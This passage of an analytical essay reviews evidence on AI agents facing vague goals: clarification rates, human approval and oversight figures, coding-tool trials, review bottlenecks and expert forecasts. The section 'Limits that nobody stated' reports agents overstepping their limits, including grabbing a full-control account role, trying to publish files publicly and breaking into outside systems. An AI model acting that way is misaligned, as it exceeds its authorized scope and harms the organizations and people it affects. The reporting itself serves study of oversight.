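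| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The 13% is a poor estimate of how often vague requests cause trouble, because it includes only gaps that the agent noticed. If the agent missed a gap and guessed wrong, the case may appear among the users' corrections, or nowhere if the user missed it too. Offering a choice of approaches can also be a way to settle an open goal. HiL-Bench could count missed gaps because its tasks contained planted ones, but Anthropic has no list of the gaps in real requests. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the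 wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features may affect how often it asks. Still, Claude asks more often as tasks become more complex, which is some evidence that it responds to its own uncertainty.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without step-by-step approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. The share of turns that users interrupted also rose with experience, from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic attributes this to newcomers checking each action beforehand, while experienced users watch and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

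According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests to take a single action but rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. Some difference is expected because most single actions are routine, but people also seem to pay more attention to the agent's plan than to each step. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced step-by-step approval with an automatic check as the default on most subscription plans.

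Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 coding sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the important decisions and separated planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) from execution (which files to change, what code to write). People made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. If the monthly report followed this pattern, the manager would still decide most of what "more useful" meant.

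People who knew more about the task also got better results. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the classifier judged that the user had achieved the aim and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached this standard in 15% of sessions, and people with intermediate or greater expertise did so in 28% to 33%. Expertise here means knowledge of the task rather than of programming, so an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she can tell Claude exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce. The result is hard to interpret because the classifier rated expertise partly by how precisely users framed their directions. The experts may have succeeded because they knew the subject, because they wrote better specifications, or both.

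### Narrow tasks and human checks

Companies that build agents often specify much of the task before anyone uses them. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main results come from 86 survey responses about systems in use or in pilot trials.

Sixteen of the 20 teams used workflows with a set sequence of tasks. For example, one agent that helps doctors get approval from insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent works independently within each step but can't change the overall objective. Only one team allowed unconstrained exploration, and only in an isolated test environment with strict automatic checks. In the survey, 68% of the agents ran for at most ten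 steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. People checked the output of 74% of the systems whose developers described their evaluation methods.

The teams said they limited autonomy to keep their agents reliable. Outside programming, they could seldom rely on quick automatic tests. The insurance team, for example, learns of some errors only when a claim loses money or a patient's approval is delayed. In Simon's terms, the developers turn an ill-structured problem into a series of better-structured ones, and the agent never receives the original problem. The compulsory price check in Project Vend worked similarly.

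This is evidence of what developers trusted agents to do in 2025, which may be less than the agents could have done. An insurer might want fixed steps even with a perfect agent, because its procedures and regulators require them. Pan and colleagues also recruited largely through their professional networks, and they don't present their percentages as estimates for the whole industry. Much stronger models have appeared since.

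Requiring a person's approval doesn't guarantee a careful check either. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval, and only 13.6% rejected it. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. But the result suggests that human approval steps may involve much less human judgement than the survey figures imply.

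### Tasks that never reach the agent

Usage records have a selection problem, because people mostly delegate tasks they expect the agent to do well. Suppose an office has 100 clear tasks, on which an agent would succeed 90% of the time, and 100 vague ones, on which it would succeed 40% of the time. The staff give it 90 of the clear tasks, and it succeeds on 81. They also give it the 20 most promising vague tasks, and it succeeds on 14. The records then show 95 successes in 110 attempts, or 86%, although the agent would have succeeded on only 65% of all the work. The gap in success rates between clear and vague tasks also appears to be 20 percentage points instead of 50.

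A user may also settle a vague goal before typing. The manager might spend a morning asking her sales staff what they need, then give the agent a precise request, and the records would contain only an easy task. Anthropic's success rates leave out a further 7.7% of sessions in which the classifier found no clear goal. This is reasonable because success can't be judged without a goal, but it removes some of the sessions that would be most informative about vague requests.

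Selection can also hide progress, since the success rate may stay the same if users give better agents harder work. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the estimated market value of the average session rose by 27%. Because the mix of tasks was changing so quickly, success rates from different months can't be compared directly.

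### Randomized trials of AI coding tools

Random assignment avoids part of this problem. In a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected it to make them faster.

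That result is now out of date. METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

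METR considers even these figures unreliable, because selection affected the trial too. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part held back certain tasks for the same reason. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because developers withheld the work on which AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers struggled to record their time when they worked on something else while an agent ran.

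In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR is sceptical that the gains are this large. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how far developers had misjudged their speed in 2025.

### More code and somewhat more software

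*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a business software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The measure was merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project has accepted. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

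The raw increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusted for changes that affected all developers in the same month. Their main estimate of the increase is 1.46 times. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%. Neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

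Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose too. But the gain was concentrated in newer projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects created since 2022, and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Older code often depends on decisions that nobody wrote down, so missing context could be part of the reason. The newer projects also used more modern technology, and He and colleagues can't separate the two explanations.

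Reviewing the code became the bottleneck. The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers covered much of the difference. Developers reverted changes at no higher a rate than before, which suggests that quality didn't suddenly collapse, though the revert rate would miss code that works but is hard to maintain.

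In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the gains from AI tools through to software releases, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. With all generations of tools combined, commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%.

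Comparing the 180% rise in commits with the 30% rise in releases is slightly unfair. As Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, the researchers didn't estimate an effect on releases for the most autonomous agents, which can't release software directly. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. A simplified version with equal weights is

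$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

where $A$ is the work that arrives from the earlier stage, $H$ is the human effort at this one, and $Y$ is the output. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which makes $\rho$ equal to −3. If $A$ and $H$ both start at 1 and AI raises $A$ to 2.8, output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by just 26%, because people would still have to review and release it. The researchers inferred the elasticity from the shrinking gains themselves, so it describes the strength of the bottleneck but doesn't identify its cause.

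### Review, demand and unclear goals

Limited review capacity could produce these results even if every request were clear, so they don't necessarily show that agents write code well but are poor at deciding what software to make. At He and colleagues' company, AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance, but didn't go through more rounds of revision. This suggests busy reviewers more than agents that had misunderstood the task. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code needed 11.8% more rounds than human code.

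Demand may be another limit. Demirer and colleagues found more new applications in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new applications in their first three months hadn't increased in any of the four. The additional applications may be poor, or people may need time to find them. Teams may also put more changes into each release without releasing more often, in which case counting releases would understate the improvement.

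Unclear goals probably still matter. Demirer and colleagues list testing, polishing and adjusting a product to suit its market among the work that remains for people, and much of this is finding out what users want. But neither dataset records why a change was delayed or a project was never released. A company could find out by having reviewers note whether each delayed change was waiting for attention, had a fault or solved the wrong problem.

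### Limits that nobody stated

Users rarely list everything an agent mustn't do, and in AM-Bench, agents that weren't told the constraints broke at least one in every task they completed. Agents also exceeded their authority outside benchmarks in 2026. Anthropic reports that an agent its staff had asked to set up read-only access to billing data tried to use a role with full control of the account. Another agent couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. An automatic check stopped both attempts. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed more serious cases, in which agents under test had broken into outside organizations' systems. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

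An incident proves that a failure can happen. To estimate how often it happens, a company also needs to know how many times an agent could have failed in that way and how many failures went unnoticed. The same three incident reports could come from 1,000 sessions or 10 million, and the first case would be much more alarming. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, Anthropic found serious harmful actions that users hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, these percentages aren't rates for ordinary use. Withholding a model doesn't imply a high failure rate either, because a developer may reasonably do so over a rare failure if a single case could do enough damage.

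## What researchers expect, and why they disagree

Expert forecasts of how well agents will handle vague goals in a few years are weak evidence. It is too early to check most of them, and many of the forecasters have a stake in the answer. Anthropic sells language models. Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of the field, have each founded a company to build something different. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who helped lead the shadow evaluations, are known for doubting that AI progress will be explosive. The forecasters' reasons are more useful than the dates they predict, because researchers can test some of those reasons now.

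### The expert panel and its record

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI), conducted between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The respondents were AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and other specialists, along with superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that handled vague requests badly would almost certainly fall short, since some occupations consist largely of such requests.

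The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The condition makes a difference. An 80% chance that it happens at all, and a 50% chance of 2050 or earlier if it does, give about a 40% chance by 2050. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 75% in 2065, so the overall chance would pass 50% only in the late 2050s. (Combining medians like this is approximate.)

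The experts also disagree widely. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Most forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies predicted.

On benchmarks, the forecasters have been too cautious. In the spring survey, the median expert expected METR's 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert also expected an 8-hour horizon by 2030. That is only 1.4 doublings beyond 3.1 hours, which would take less than six months if the horizon doubles every four months. An earlier miss was larger. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad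 in July 2025, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

This record doesn't show that the panel is also too cautious about vague goals, because Olympiad problems and METR's tasks have a definite test of success. Perhaps the forecasters underestimate steady exponential growth in general, and their AGI dates are probably too late as well. Or perhaps they underestimated only how much checkable rewards would help on checkable tasks, which would be weak evidence about vaguer tasks such as the manager's monthly report. Since both explanations fit the same misses, the institute could collect forecasts of results that depend on human judgement, such as the automation rate on freelance projects, and see whether the panel underestimates those too.

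### More of the same training

Anthropic expects the gap to keep closing. *When AI builds itself*, which it published in June 2026, states that its engineers can hand Claude an underspecified problem and let it work out the method, although people still supply the goal. On the most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, tens of thousands of training jobs began crashing after a routine upgrade. An engineer gave Claude access to the system with very little explanation, and in about two hours Claude found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix.

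A Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded, and the mix of tasks changed over time. Everyone in the example also agreed that the jobs should stop crashing, so it is good evidence that an agent can find an unstated method but much weaker evidence that it can work out an unstated goal.

Anthropic also tested judgement more directly, using 129 moments in real investigations when a person had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with the person's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. These results show that newer models are improving, but not that models have better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the person had gone wrong.

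Anthropic concedes that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals, and that it is unclear whether current methods can fix this. It suspects that research taste will turn out like explaining jokes, which models once did badly and now do well. It also thinks that even the "squishier" abilities it can measure, such as code quality, have followed the same curve as other abilities.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, turns a similar expectation into dates. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would keep even if the price were losing all its human software engineers. The simplest version of its method starts from the uplift $u$, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and assumes that $u-1$ doubles at regular intervals. The wait is then

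$$t = D \log_2 \frac{u_{\text{AC}} - 1}{u_0 - 1}$$

where $u_0$ is today's uplift, $u_{\text{AC}}$ is the uplift at which the automated coder arrives and $D$ is the doubling time. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates these at 2, 20 and 5 months. The wait from August 2026 is therefore 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which leads to spring 2028. If today's uplift were only 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, the wait would be about 44 months.

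Kokotajlo is somewhat more confident because extrapolating time horizons and company revenue gave nearly the same date. But he guessed the inputs for all three methods, so they may share his biases. The group has also moved its dates both later and earlier. In January, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group had pushed its forecast for autonomous coding back to the early 2030s. Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The latest forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

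An automated coder could still depend on people to decide what software to build. Kokotajlo's co-author Eli Lifland sets his own dates later than those from the group's forecasting model, partly because the model may contain unnoticed mistakes and partly because suitable training data may run short. A data shortage is more likely to matter for vague goals than for coding.

### Learning on the job

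AI companies are betting that a model trained on millions of checkable tasks will become a general problem solver that copes with errors and ambiguity. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) that for this training to work, a task must also be "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies of the model can attempt it from the same starting point. An order from an online shop is easy to check, but the shop will block a thousand agents that try the same checkout. Developers can build a copy of the shop, but not of an election campaign or a new company, where the result takes months and nobody can replay it. To become good at such work, a model has to learn a lot from very little experience.

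Much of the relevant experience is also specific to a person or workplace. Patel wrote in June 2025 that Claude 4 Opus could rewrite the transcripts of his podcast, but he still hired a person because the model couldn't learn his preferences over time. Similarly, the manager's new assistant might misjudge her first report but do better by the sixth, having learned things she may never have put into words, such as which figures she asks about and whose complaints she takes seriously.

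Patel's remedy is continual learning, in which a model's weights, the numbers set during training, keep changing as people use it. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton make a related argument that agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions over long periods. A user could state a broad aim, such as getting fitter, and the system would derive a reward from measurements like heart rate and sleep, then adjust the reward if the user was unhappy. This addresses vague goals directly, but the measurements would still be a proxy for the user's aim and could omit something the user cares about.

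Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously. He estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (October 2026). His "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's approximations always need updating. Networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, a well-known obstacle to continuous learning that Sutton calls "totally curable".

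Others who accept that continual learning matters disagree about how hard it is to achieve. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, shares Patel's concern, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers the problem easier than it looks. Amodei's colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. But in October 2026, Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* still described the weights of released models as frozen. Patel mentions the coding tool Cursor as a partial exception, because it keeps updating one of its models from more than 400 million requests a day. However, that model learns the same thing from all programmers, which is what suggested edits they accept.

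### Long contexts and saved notes

Models learn much more efficiently from their context than in training, and Patel acknowledges that an agent might not need new weights if six months of work fitted in its context. The manager's comments on six reports would already fit easily.

Keeping a whole job in context would take a lot of memory. For Llama 3 70B, an older open model, each token in the context adds about 320 kilobytes of working memory. If an employee's messages, documents and meetings came to 50,000 tokens a day, six months of them would need about 2 terabytes. Newer designs compress this memory, so Patel is less concerned about storage than about two other problems. One is that models may get worse at using contexts longer than those they trained on, which Amodei described to him. The other is that models don't carry what they learn in one session over to the next.

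Saved notes let a system keep some of what it learns. In August 2026, Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* compared relying on such notes to having a line of students learn the saxophone, where each student has one try, writes notes for the next and leaves. Patel argues that no student will play well on the first attempt, however good the notes become.

The analogy is convincing for skills that the model lacks. But a language model can already write reports, so a note from last month may be enough to remind it how this one should be done. "Finance must approve changes to published totals" works well as a note. It is harder to write down which odd figures will worry the manager, though an agent could save examples of her reactions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, is less sceptical than Patel and thinks that better set-up and tools would solve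 much of the transcript problem. Notes fail when the agent records the wrong things, and the agents in the shadow evaluations seem to have lost track of instructions when the harness condensed their histories.

On-policy self-distillation is one way to move such learning into the weights. The model works through a long session and builds up context. A copy without that context then attempts similar work, and training brings the copy's word-by-word predictions closer to those of the experienced version. This requires no score. Patel imagines a model that works beside someone for a week in late 2027 and absorbs what it learned if the person gives it a thumbs-up. But the copy would also learn the experienced version's mistakes. If that version had wrongly concluded that the manager likes short reports, and she approved the week's work anyway, the copy would keep making that mistake.

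The experimental evidence is encouraging but narrow. Mint describes research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a model with one billion parameters wrote its own training notes and updated its weights from them. The model went from solving none of a set of puzzles to over 70%. But those puzzles had right answers, and a system has to infer the manager's preferences from what she says and does.

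### A different kind of system, or a slow world

LeCun thinks more language-model training will not be enough. He said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that predicting the next word works well for code and mathematics because their sequences are predictable, but that most real-world information is not (reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). A teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, but no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere. His company, AMI Labs, is building "world models", which learn physical and causal regularities and predict the results of possible actions.

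He supports this with a calculation, reported on 30 November in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, which he rounds up to 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, which comes to 115 terabytes of visual data. He concludes that text alone can never produce human-level AI.

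The comparison shows that text isn't the only large source of data, but bytes are a poor measure of what a learner gets from data. Much of what a child sees in one second repeats the second before, and people who are blind from birth still learn to reason about causes and other people's wishes. The leading models also train on images. LeCun's case is stronger for robots than for the monthly report, where the hard part is working out what several people want. It does apply to the part of that task that involves predicting the effects of an action, such as whether deleting an appendix will break another department's spreadsheet.

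Kapoor and Narayanan attribute more of the limit to factors outside the model. Their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, argued that benchmarks measure the parts of a job that are easy to measure. A high score on the bar exam, for instance, is weak evidence of skill at legal practice, because lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. They also argued that organizations change slowly even when a technology works. On that view, a company might take years to decide which goals an agent may interpret for itself, who is responsible for its mistakes and which unwritten rules to write down.

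In its latest essay, AI as Normal Technology leaves open whether more targeted training and better harnesses could soon overcome the weaknesses it found in open-ended research. It warns, however, that other bottlenecks may become visible only once the current ones are gone. For example, few people saw the importance of good training environments until those environments proved useful.

Patel (2025) rejects the slow-adoption argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calling it "cope for missing capabilities", meaning an excuse for what models can't do. His view implies that companies will adopt agents quickly once the agents can learn a job, while Kapoor and Narayanan's implies a period when capable agents exist but most firms still give them narrow tasks. The fixed workflows companies used in 2025 are consistent with both views.

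### Whether skill transfers from checkable work

All these forecasts depend partly on whether training with checkable rewards improves judgement elsewhere. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, but the tasks were verifiable. Zvi's *AI #196* (26 November 2026) describes a rapid succession of new mathematical proofs by AI but calls AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing. That is one commentator's opinion, but it is the pattern we would expect if skills transferred weakly from checkable tasks to others.

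Repeated shadow evaluations would be a better test, and Kapoor and Narayanan plan to run them regularly. If experts began to accept papers from agents whose extra training was only on checkable tasks, Kapoor and Narayanan would have reason to expect faster progress, and Patel's case for learning on the job would weaken. If companies spent many times more on such training and the papers still failed for the same reasons, Anthropic would have reason to doubt that taste will improve as other abilities have. Neither result would be strong evidence for or against LeCun's view. His examples suggest that he would give more weight to a robot that used a language model to do an unfamiliar household job without special training.

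### Whether agents can learn to ask and remember

The rise in HiL-Bench scores during 2026 supports Anthropic's position on asking questions, since models became much better at asking without a new kind of system. Remembering a particular person's wishes over months is the harder problem. A company could test how well agents do this by assigning them to managers for half a year. One group of agents would keep notes, a second would keep a long context, and a third would update its weights. The company would also assign human assistants new to the job for comparison, and researchers would count how many corrections each agent and assistant needed.

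If the note-keeping agents improved as fast as the human assistants, Patel's main argument would fail for this kind of work. If the number of corrections the agents needed stopped falling while the assistants' kept falling, those who hold the first view would have to propose more than better tools. Results from the third group would show whether continual learning supplies what is missing. If that group levelled off too, Sutton and Patel would need an explanation other than frozen weights.

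### Whether messy tasks follow the trend

Anthropic and the AI Futures Project extrapolate from trends measured mostly on software tasks. METR found that models improved at similar rates on its messier and cleaner tasks, but the finding covers only the period up to May 2025 and tasks that were not very messy. Researchers would need to test several generations of models on the same set of much messier tasks, with human judges, to find out whether the trends hold there too.

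If agents' progress on messy tasks stayed a constant time behind their progress on clean ones, that would support the first view, even if the delay were long. A growing delay would count against that view and would fit either Patel's explanation or LeCun's, so researchers would also have to check whether agents that learn on the job, or that use world models, fell behind more slowly. Kapoor and Narayanan could accept a constant delay and still expect slow change, because the result would only show what agents can do when someone hands them a messy task. They should reconsider if company records changed, for example if the share of planning decisions that people made in Claude Code sessions fell steeply from 70% and the results were at least as good as before.
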